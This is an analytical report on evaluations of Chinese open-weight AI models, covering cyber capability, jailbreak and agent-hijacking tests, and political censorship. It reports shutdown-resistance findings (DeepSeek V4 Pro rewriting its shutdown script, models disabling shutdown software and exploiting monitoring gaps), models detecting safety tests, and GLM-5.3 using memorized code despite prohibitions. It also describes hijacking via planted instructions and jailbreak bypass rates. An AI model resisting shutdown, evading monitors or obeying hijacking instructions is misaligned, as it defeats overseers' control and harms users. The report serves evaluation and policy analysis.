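CAISI fitted a separate IRT scale to its cyber tests and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. The two agencies used different tasks but matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model and found the same lag of about four months. Their results are not entirely independent, because CAISI ran its tests with Inspect, a software package from UK AISI, and a fault in it could affect both.

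CAISI's score draws mainly on two public benchmarks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to write code that exploits a flaw, and it earns credit for up to 16 results, from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult security puzzles, each solved by finding a hidden piece of text. The scores below are percentages with standard errors.

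| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

GLM-5.2 trailed every American model in the table on both tests, but the order of the American models depends on the task. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points at writing exploits but did not lead on the puzzles. Epoch AI likewise observed that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare these two models were nearly saturated, and that the difference between the models became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench.

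GLM-5.2 can come out ahead on a narrow enough task. The security company Semgrep tested how well AI tools find one common type of flaw in web applications. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports an F1 score of about 39 percent for GLM-5.2, against 32 to 37 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code. (F1 combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reported flaws that are real.) This result is compatible with CAISI's, because finding a flaw and writing a working exploit for it are different skills.

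### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Axios reported that Z.ai improved the model's cyber skills by having it practice in controlled environments. According to Z.ai's own results, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and confirming flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

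The ExploitBench figure was more surprising because it was over twice what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2 a month earlier. Z.ai, a listed company selling access to the model, also had an interest in high scores. Outsiders could check the claim once the weights came out.

In its September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne.

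Fasano and colleagues reported Anthropic's tests the same month, comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview since April because of its cyber abilities. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) on ExploitBench, compared with 56 (14 percent) for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce that difference. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did.

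Anthropic also had a security expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in the JavaScript engine of a popular browser and built a working attack from them. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. Since the flaws hadn't been known before, GLM-5.3 can't have remembered them from its training data. But this was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

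In simulated tests from the same report, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while none of them worked on Claude models with their usual protections. As Blanco notes, the simulation executed no code, so it measured whether the model would cooperate with an attacker, not whether the attack would work. The top of the range also depends on having the weights, which nobody outside Anthropic has for Claude. That part of the comparison reflects Z.ai's decision to release the model more than the quality of its safety training.

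Anthropic has a commercial reason to present a free competitor as dangerous. It has less reason to exaggerate how close that competitor comes to its own restricted model, although a dramatic result would support its argument that such models need strict controls. Both Z.ai and Anthropic therefore stood to gain from a high capability score for GLM-5.3, but for opposite reasons.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which belongs to a government agency and sells no rival model, is a useful check on both. It published its results on October 30, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes them in detail. The institute ran ExploitBench with one attempt per task and a limit of 300 exchanges. GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 points out of 16, or 52 percent, close to Z.ai's own figure. It reached the benchmark's highest level on eight of the 41 tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8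 and none for GLM-5.2.

The institute warned against reading too much into this result. It tested V8 alone, without a real browser's other protections, and all 41 flaws were already public, so the model's training data may have included explanations or solutions.

Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on a complete browser in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, published by Epoch AI. The model produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The flaws it exploited were also already known.

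The AI security company Irregular tested longer attacks. It ran the released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios, based partly on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar, though not identical, assessment.

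Irregular also found direct evidence that memory can inflate cyber scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it spot what had changed. The model kept doing this in other tests that explicitly prohibited it. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so the problem doesn't necessarily favor GLM-5.3 in a comparison. But it makes success on familiar software weaker evidence that a model can find flaws in unfamiliar software.

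Epoch AI's cyber index combines results from many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Why the results differ

ExploitBench makes it possible to compare several of these tests directly. The table shows each tester's average score as a percentage of the maximum.

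| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | – | 54.4 | – |
| CAISI | 21.4 | about 61 | 38.1 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first attempt | 17.5 | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected | 21.0 | 52.1 | – |

Apart from the Japanese institute's first attempt, the scores agree fairly well. Those for GLM-5.2 differ by less than half a point, and Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.3 also held up. CAISI's figure is higher because it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 49 percent chance of solving it at least once in three tries. Repeated attempts also raise Irregular's count of scenarios completed "at least once."

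The institute's first test of GLM-5.3 was badly flawed. The model scored 0.61 points out of 16, far below its predecessor. Staff found from the records that it had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it had written there earned nothing. The test software had also kept the model's reasoning in only 6.4 percent of exchanges. After staff changed three settings that controlled whether the model reasoned before acting and whether it could see its earlier reasoning, its score rose almost fourteenfold.

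GLM-5.2's score rose only from 2.80 to 3.37 after the same changes. A fault in the setup can therefore reverse the ranking of two models even if both run under the same conditions. The institute changed all three settings together, so it couldn't tell which had mattered most. It also kept its earlier score for Opus 4.8, though that model might have done better with better settings too. But CAISI's higher score for Opus 4.8 is well below every corrected or independent score for GLM-5.3.

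Evaluators noticed this fault because they knew that GLM-5.3 should beat GLM-5.2, and because Z.ai and CAISI had already published much higher scores. An error that lowered a model's score by a quarter would be far harder to spot. If UK AISI slightly underestimated the open-weight models, as it suspects, it also slightly overestimated how far they lag.

Tight token limits could have had a similar effect, but probably didn't on UK AISI's short tasks. When UK AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens for each, it matched the open-weight models with the same closed ones as before. The type of limit may matter more for GLM-5.3, since a token limit would put it at a disadvantage and a spending limit would favor it. On the 40 tasks where the Japanese institute could compare all three models, GLM-5.3 used the most tokens before its first result, 11.3 million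 on average, but they cost an estimated $3.70, against $7.26 for Opus 4.8.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which model GLM-5.3 is compared with. It nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests but trailed the later Mythos 5 by almost 24 points in Z.ai's tests. Both results can be correct, and a headline that mentions only "Mythos" could be based on either.

The size of the gap also depends on the length of the attack. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on UK AISI's short tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. GLM-5.3 showed a similar pattern. It was close to Mythos Preview at writing single exploits but far behind GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's scenarios, though the comparison is imperfect because GPT-6 Astra is newer than Mythos Preview. Z.ai may have made more progress on exploits than on long attacks because practice on separate flaws is easier to set up and score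 automatically.

This might also explain part of the difference between CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months. Four months before GLM-5.3's launch was April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared and the frontier advanced abruptly. Six to seven months before the launch was January or February. An evaluator who gives more weight to exploit writing will place GLM-5.3 near the April models, and one who uses a broader mixture of tasks may place it lower. Because of the April jump, even a small disagreement about GLM-5.3's ability could add two months or more to its estimated lag.

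### The claim that a six-month lag no longer holds

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI in the American economy. They wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, cybersecurity above all. They cited Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview and NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. NIST's finding alone does not show how far GLM-5.3 is from American models, so the claim depends on Anthropic's comparison and on lag estimates such as these.

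| Evaluator and test | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |
| CAISI, cyber scale | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| CAISI, cyber assessment | GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The committees were right that nobody should count on a six-month lag. Two government agencies had measured a lag of about four months for GLM-5.2 before GLM-5.3 appeared, and Anthropic's tests suggest a similar lag for writing exploits. But the evidence doesn't show that the lag has fallen below six months across cybersecurity as a whole. It was six months or slightly more on Epoch AI's broader index, and almost seven months in UK AISI's test of a long attack.

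The claim also mixes two ways of measuring the lag. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview, which is the relevant figure for defenders who want to know how soon an ability will spread. But when the committees published their report, Mythos Preview was seven months old and American companies had stronger models, so GLM-5.3 was by then more than six months behind. A newer Chinese model may have been closer, but CAISI had published no cyber test of one.

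How much a six-month lag would improve safety is a separate question. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to fix flaws using the best closed models before attackers get similar tools without restrictions. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence on October 6 that anything had changed, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Blanco points out that attacks may have happened without anyone tracing them to a particular model.

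The committees' example of harm involved a different developer. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. In UK AISI's study, DeepSeek's V4 Pro had trailed GLM-5.2 on the short tasks and the simulated network. If the reports are correct, attackers are already succeeding with models well behind the frontier.

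## Tests of safeguards and resistance to hijacking

An attacker who wants help from an AI model needs one that is capable and also complies with harmful requests. Evaluators test compliance by sending the model such requests and counting how many it refuses. They also test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker targets the model's user by hiding instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. If the attack works, the agent follows those instructions instead of doing the user's task.

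### What the tests measure

CAISI has a private set of 30 harmful cyber requests, covering attack planning, exploits, malicious code, sabotage and ways around common defenses. Each request states a malicious or unauthorized purpose, because security professionals also write exploits and a refusal would otherwise be hard to interpret. CAISI sends each request first on its own and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on the model being tested.

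A second AI model judges whether each answer fully complies with the request. CAISI also counts how many keywords from a list written for that question appear in the answer. This count measures detail, which matters because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then give a vague answer. A similar test uses sensitive biology questions, but it measures only compliance and detail, so a fluent wrong answer counts as much as a correct one.

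CAISI's hijacking test, HijackEval, puts the agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI plants an attack in one of these and checks whether the agent carries out any of the attacker's task. In earlier tests, NIST used tasks such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or emailing a personalized phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

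CAISI pairs each of four malicious tasks with each of three places to hide the instructions, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination, it finds which of 31 public attacks works best on one set of scenarios, then measures that attack's success rate on another set. Using the same scenarios for both steps would exaggerate the success rate, because luck usually accounts for part of the top attack's lead.

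Public attacks are a fairly easy test, since developers can train their models to resist them and real attackers keep inventing new ones. CAISI therefore also uses an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. After each attempt, it records how successful the best attack so far is. This test is narrower, covering only one malicious task and one place to hide the attacker's instructions.

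### The DeepSeek results of September 2025

CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation found large differences between DeepSeek's models and American ones on both kinds of test. According to NIST, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login credentials.

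A company can't judge how risky an agent is from the ratio alone. DeepSeek's rate could have been 12 percent against an American average of 1 percent, or 60 percent against 5 percent. Since DeepSeek's rate can't exceed 100 percent, the American average must have been about 8 percent or less.

NIST found that, with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. TechRepublic reported ranges for public jailbreaks of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models. A person with no special skill could copy a prompt from the internet and get DeepSeek's models to answer almost any request in the test.

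The hijacking figure was still in use nine months later. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, stated in the present tense that "DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions. By then R1-0528 was a year old and DeepSeek had released V4.

### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

GLM-5.2 did much better. None of the public attacks hijacked it. CAISI's automated system needed more attempts to find attacks that worked on GLM-5.2 than on the other open-weight models, but fewer than on the closed American ones. CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. That caution is reasonable because the automated search covered only one malicious task.

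A model that blocks every known attack can still be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. If this pattern holds for GLM-5.2, an attack that hijacks a well-defended American model may also work on GLM-5.2.

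Open weights also help attackers prepare. An attacker who knows that a company uses GLM-5.2 can practice hijacking an identical copy, and the company will not see the failed attempts.

GLM-5.2 refused the 30 malicious cyber requests most of the time, even with the most effective jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed. In the July tests, it appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese models. Its apparent large improvement on DeepSeek's 94 percent compliance rate is less reliable, because CAISI may not have used the same requests and jailbreaks in both years.

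GLM-5.2 behaved differently when CAISI asked it to develop exploits as an agent. It never refused on 10 tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 messages each. A model that refused 26 percent of such tasks would have about a 5 percent chance of refusing none of the ten, so the result makes frequent refusals unlikely but does not rule out occasional ones. UK AISI and CAISI similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network.

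The likely reason is that the exploit tasks, unlike the 30 requests, don't state a malicious purpose. An attacker can leave the purpose out. But a model that refused all exploit work would be less useful to defenders, who write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious. A developer can try to help defenders without helping attackers by checking who the user is. According to eWeek, Z.ai added safeguards against malicious requests to GLM-5.3 and restricted sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. Such restrictions on a service can't stop someone who runs a downloaded copy, and Anthropic found that simple techniques usually got past the model's own refusals.

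GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. This shows weaker biology safeguards, but not that the model could help someone make a weapon, because CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right. CAISI also describes these questions as "sensitive", whereas its cyber requests are openly malicious. A biologist might legitimately want some of the answers, but outsiders can't judge how many because the questions are private.

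### Comparing models with and without filters

In CAISI's safeguard tests, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same filters the public gets, including any classifiers (programs that screen for particular subjects) the developer had turned on. The self-hosted Chinese models had no filters.

This comparison is useful to a company choosing between an American API and a self-hosted Chinese model, but less useful for judging how well Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse. In the biology test, for example, an American company's classifier may have blocked questions that the company's model would have answered.

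| Set-up | What it measures |
|---|---|
| American models with filters, Chinese models without | How safe each model is in the form a customer would normally run it |
| All models without filters | How well each developer trained its model to refuse |
| All models with their operators' filters | How hard each commercial service is to misuse |
| Chinese models with their refusals removed | How much help a determined attacker could get |

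CAISI's July safeguard tests used the set-up in the top row. CAISI had switched off the American models' filters for its capability tests, so it could perhaps have done so for the safeguard tests too. It could also test an American open-weight model under the same conditions as the Chinese ones. The September 2025 evaluation included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the American models in the July safeguard tests were all closed.

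CAISI never queried Z.ai's or DeepSeek's API, so its results also don't show how well the filters on Chinese commercial services work. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, published some evidence on this in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested an updated V4 Pro with and without guardrails. DeepSeek paid for the work but did not review or change the findings, and the fee did not depend on them.

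The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Comparison models included an earlier V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of whether the model would resist being turned off, V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40 percent of cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them, according to *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026). Filters can block an action without changing the model's tendency to attempt it, so people who download V4 Pro are likely to see behavior closer to the 40 percent figure unless they add their own protections.

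Concordia AI also used adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker adjusts the prompt based on the model's answers. These lowered V4 Pro's safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. No gain was as large as the 65-point drop, so the guardrails can't have fully offset the loss in the worst-affected area.

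With guardrails on, V4 Pro was as safe as comparable open-weight models or safer. Its dangerous capabilities were below the frontier in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a real online target by itself. Concordia AI warned that lower dangerous capability doesn't mean lower risk in use, because a weaker model that complies can help an attacker more than a stronger one that refuses.

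Earlier tests had similar results. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese safety group had found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in previous versions, but that the model could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

These results may make the models look safer than they are, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Concordia AI saw signs that V4 Pro detected that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research had found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and an earlier V4 Pro.

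Comparing a model with and without a filter works best if nothing else changes. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with a copy of the weights running without one on another company's servers. But the model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, so any difference in safety could come from the reasoning, the filter or both.

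### Why prompt tests give a lower bound

Most people who want to misuse a closed model can only send it prompts. Someone with the weights can also train the model further or edit the weights so that it stops refusing. An attacker with both options will do at least as well as one limited to prompts, so CAISI treats its prompt-only results as a lower bound.

Prompt tests can underestimate the risk from closed models too, since a skilled attacker may invent a jailbreak that isn't among the 30 public ones. But the operator of a closed model can detect a new jailbreak, block it and ban the user, which Z.ai can't do for downloaded copies.

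Trained refusals still offer some protection. They may stop casual users who don't know how to alter a model, and people using a hosted copy usually can't change its weights. But refusals can't be the main defense against a capable attacker.

CAISI did not remove the model's refusals and then test its abilities, which is how an evaluator would measure what such an attacker could do. Doing so might not have changed the exploit-writing results much, because GLM-5.2 refused none of those tasks. It did refuse some biology questions, so it is less certain what an altered model could do in that field. CAISI also did not examine whether removing refusals would damage the model's other abilities.

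Hijacking is different because the company running the model wants to keep its safeguards. The company can also add filters, limit which tools the agent may use, or require a person to approve risky actions. CAISI's hijacking rates for GLM-5.2 could therefore be too high for a carefully protected system, but too low for one facing a persistent attacker with new methods.

### What Chinese developers test and publish

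Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on safeguards or agent security, according to CAISI. For the first month after release, a company deciding whether to let GLM-5.2 read its email had no figures from the developer or the US government on how easily an attacker could hijack the model.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Only 31 (3.6 percent) had a published safety result for that specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), and just nine of those had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

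Despite these figures, the companies may have tested their models and kept the results private. According to Remler, Chinese law requires developers to pass a broadly defined security assessment before they offer an AI product to the public in China. But Remler describes the rules as a means of political control, so passing the assessment is weak evidence that a model will refuse to help with a cyberattack or resist hijacking.

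DeepSeek has published some of its own safety results, in which R1 and V3 scored slightly above average in a comparison with models such as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, according to Parameter's *deepseek flags safety bypass risks in open ai models*. DeepSeek also judged R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls, and a self-hosted copy lacks these controls unless its user adds them.

Some Western companies also have poor safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on areas such as risk assessment and governance, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. But the case for testing before release is stronger for open weights, because the developer can't take them back. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* made this argument about V3.2, saying that the model probably wasn't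 capable enough to be dangerous, but that developers need to notice when a model becomes dangerous before they publish its weights.

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy of testing each model with its server filters turned off before releasing the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The tests will cover risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. Approval for DeepSeek's own service will no longer count as approval to release the weights. Each new model's documentation will also state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish the weights.

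DeepSeek did not commit to publishing its full safety analyses for its most capable models, so outsiders may still need to run their own tests. As ChinaTechNews describes them, DeepSeek's new tests would also remove only the external filters. If DeepSeek leaves the model's trained refusals in place, its results will be a lower bound for the same reason as CAISI's.

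## Tests for political censorship

When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the status of Taiwan, many Chinese models refuse to answer, leave out the main facts or repeat the Chinese government's position. Evaluators measure this by asking many such questions and classifying the answers.

### China's content rules

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Chinese government issued in 2023. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm registration for public-facing services that could influence opinion. Article 21 sets penalties under China's existing cybersecurity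 and data laws. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to the research institute CEIAS.

The registration rule applies to public services. A company can comply through the model's training, through filters on its service, or both. If it complies through training, anyone who downloads the weights gets the censorship too.

### How evaluators score the answers

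Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English. Repetition matters because a model may answer a question once and refuse it the next time.

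The researchers counted refusals by searching short answers for stock phrases. Separately, they classed an answer as completely inaccurate if it did not give the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others avoided it. A few were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

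When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model, 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, about 22 percent. BaiChuan refused most often, but its rate of completely inaccurate answers was 8 percent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent.

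Counting refusals alone can miss almost all of a model's censorship. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek's R1 censored. R1 refused outright on 2.7 percent of them and gave a stock answer favorable to China on the rest. In both cases, it skipped the written reasoning it normally produces before answering.

Omissions are harder to find, because the tester has to know what a full answer would contain. When R1 does reason, its reasoning may include what the answer leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) used 646 prompts to look for information that appeared in R1's reasoning but not in its final answer.

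### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI measures how closely a model agrees with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Its 2025 test of DeepSeek had 190 questions, according to iHLS, a security news site. CAISI checks each answer against a list of party talking points, and the "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those points that an answer agrees with. An answer that agreed with one of four talking points would score 25 percent.

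TechRepublic reported that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5 percent of the misleading talking points in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. NIST said that, overall, the three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. The ratio is large partly because the American rate is low. V3.1 still rejected or left out most of the talking points, even in Chinese.

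When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, it expanded the question set and added Spanish and Arabic. Kimi's score was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and close to zero in the other two languages. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi's 26 percent can't be compared with V3.1's 12 percent because the questions had changed.

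CAISI's censorship score measures agreement with talking points, so a model that refused every question would apparently score zero. Pan and Xu would call the same model completely censored. A low CAISI score is therefore not enough to show that a model answers freely.

In June 2026, Remler wrote that Chinese models' ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model." CAISI's results don't show such a steady trend. R1-0528 was more censored than V3.1, which DeepSeek released later, and Kimi K2 Thinking was no more censored in Chinese than the older R1-0528.

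### Tests of models from 2026

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contained no censorship results, so its most detailed findings on censorship describe models from 2025. Outside groups have run some newer tests. In 2026, CEIAS asked models about sensitive topics in countries other than China. It found official Chinese framing in about a third of Kimi's answers and a quarter of DeepSeek's, and the results varied by language. Most question lists cover only China's own affairs and would miss this framing.

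EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* for GLM-5, from early 2026, is harder to interpret. The model scored 0 out of 100 for resisting revisionist accounts of history, but 96 for resisting harms that include propaganda and disinformation. The history test covered disputed events from several countries, not just China. The zero could mean that GLM-5 is unusually bad at this, or that the test is so strict that most models fail it. Only a comparison with other models' scores on the same questions could settle this.

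### Biased questions and grading errors

A question list built from records of Chinese censorship is good at finding Chinese censorship, but it would not reveal an American model's reluctance to discuss a topic that is sensitive in the United States. Such lists also become outdated. Pan and Xu drew up theirs in June 2023, so it can't cover anything that became sensitive later.

Some lists of test prompts confuse political censorship with ordinary safety refusals. Naseh and colleagues examined an older set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of them. Many were harmful requests that happened to involve China. For their own list, they dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful, then kept the remaining questions that R1 censored. This separated censorship from safety refusals but made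 the American models the standard for what a model should answer.

R1 censored 100 percent of the questions on the English list because the list included only questions that R1 had censored in English. On translated versions of the list, R1 censored 99.6 percent of the questions in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. These figures can't show whether R1 censors more in English than in Chinese, because the list leaves out any question that R1 censored only in Chinese.

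To get a fairer rate, Naseh and colleagues had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign. But the topics came from an archive of material deleted from the Chinese internet, so R1's rate on Chinese politics in general may be lower.

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many testers use software. China Media Project (2025) describes a test by SpeechMap.ai in which an AI model sorted Chinese models' answers to 50 questions into three categories. The questions were in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a purpose-built classifier that distinguished sanitized Chinese text from other text with 91 percent accuracy.

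A grader that is 91 percent accurate can still give misleading results when censorship is rare. Suppose a model censors 5 of its 100 answers and the grader misjudges 9 percent of both the censored and the uncensored ones. The grader will flag about 4.6 censored answers and 8.6 uncensored ones, so the measured rate will be 13 percent instead of 5. Such errors could hide a small difference between two models, but they could not produce the gap between BaiChuan's 60 percent refusal rate and the American models' 0 to 3 percent.

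Even a correctly identified refusal may not be censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked models about politicians, found that some answers marked as refusals were statements that the model didn't know the person.

### Local copies and hosted services

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the filters that Chinese companies put around their models. In March 2025, the researchers asked five Chinese chatbots 80 questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. They also recorded the data passing between the server and their browser, which often included text that did not stay on the screen.

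One of the questions was "Who is the leader of China?" Qwen's server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the operator's filter then replaced it on the website with an error message warning of inappropriate content. DeepSeek's service, which was running V3, blocked answers to the same question in at least four of five attempts in each language. Someone running V3 locally, without the filter, should be able to read the answer.

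Removing the filter helps less with questions about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers asked in Chinese what happened there in 1989, the services of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao (ByteDance's chatbot) blocked the question every time, before the model began to answer. But refusals can also come from the weights. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to discuss the square's historical significance, the model replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Ablove and colleagues recorded the same sentence 36 times on DeepSeek's website, as output from V3 rather than the filter. DeepSeek's website shows no warning when it blocks a question, so an ordinary user can't tell the two kinds of refusal apart.

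The results for V3 come closest to a direct comparison of the two conditions. On DeepSeek's own service, the filter blocked 88 of the 240 question versions (37 percent) at least once. When Naseh and colleagues ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, away from DeepSeek's filters, it censored 13 percent of the questions that R1 had censored. The two teams used different questions, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure the filter's effect. To measure it, a tester would need to ask the same version of V3 the same questions on a private server and on DeepSeek's website.

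Filters can also affect tests run through an API. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' answers about Taiwan's sovereignty through a third-party API service. Some sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max returned error codes, which suggests that a filter blocked those prompts before they reached the model.

The distinction may also explain why testers disagree about the effect of language. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, while CAISI found large differences between languages. The table compares tests of weights with tests of operators' filters, in percentages.

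| Model and access | What the test counted | English | Simplified Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, downloaded weights | Party talking points the model agreed with | 5 | 12 |
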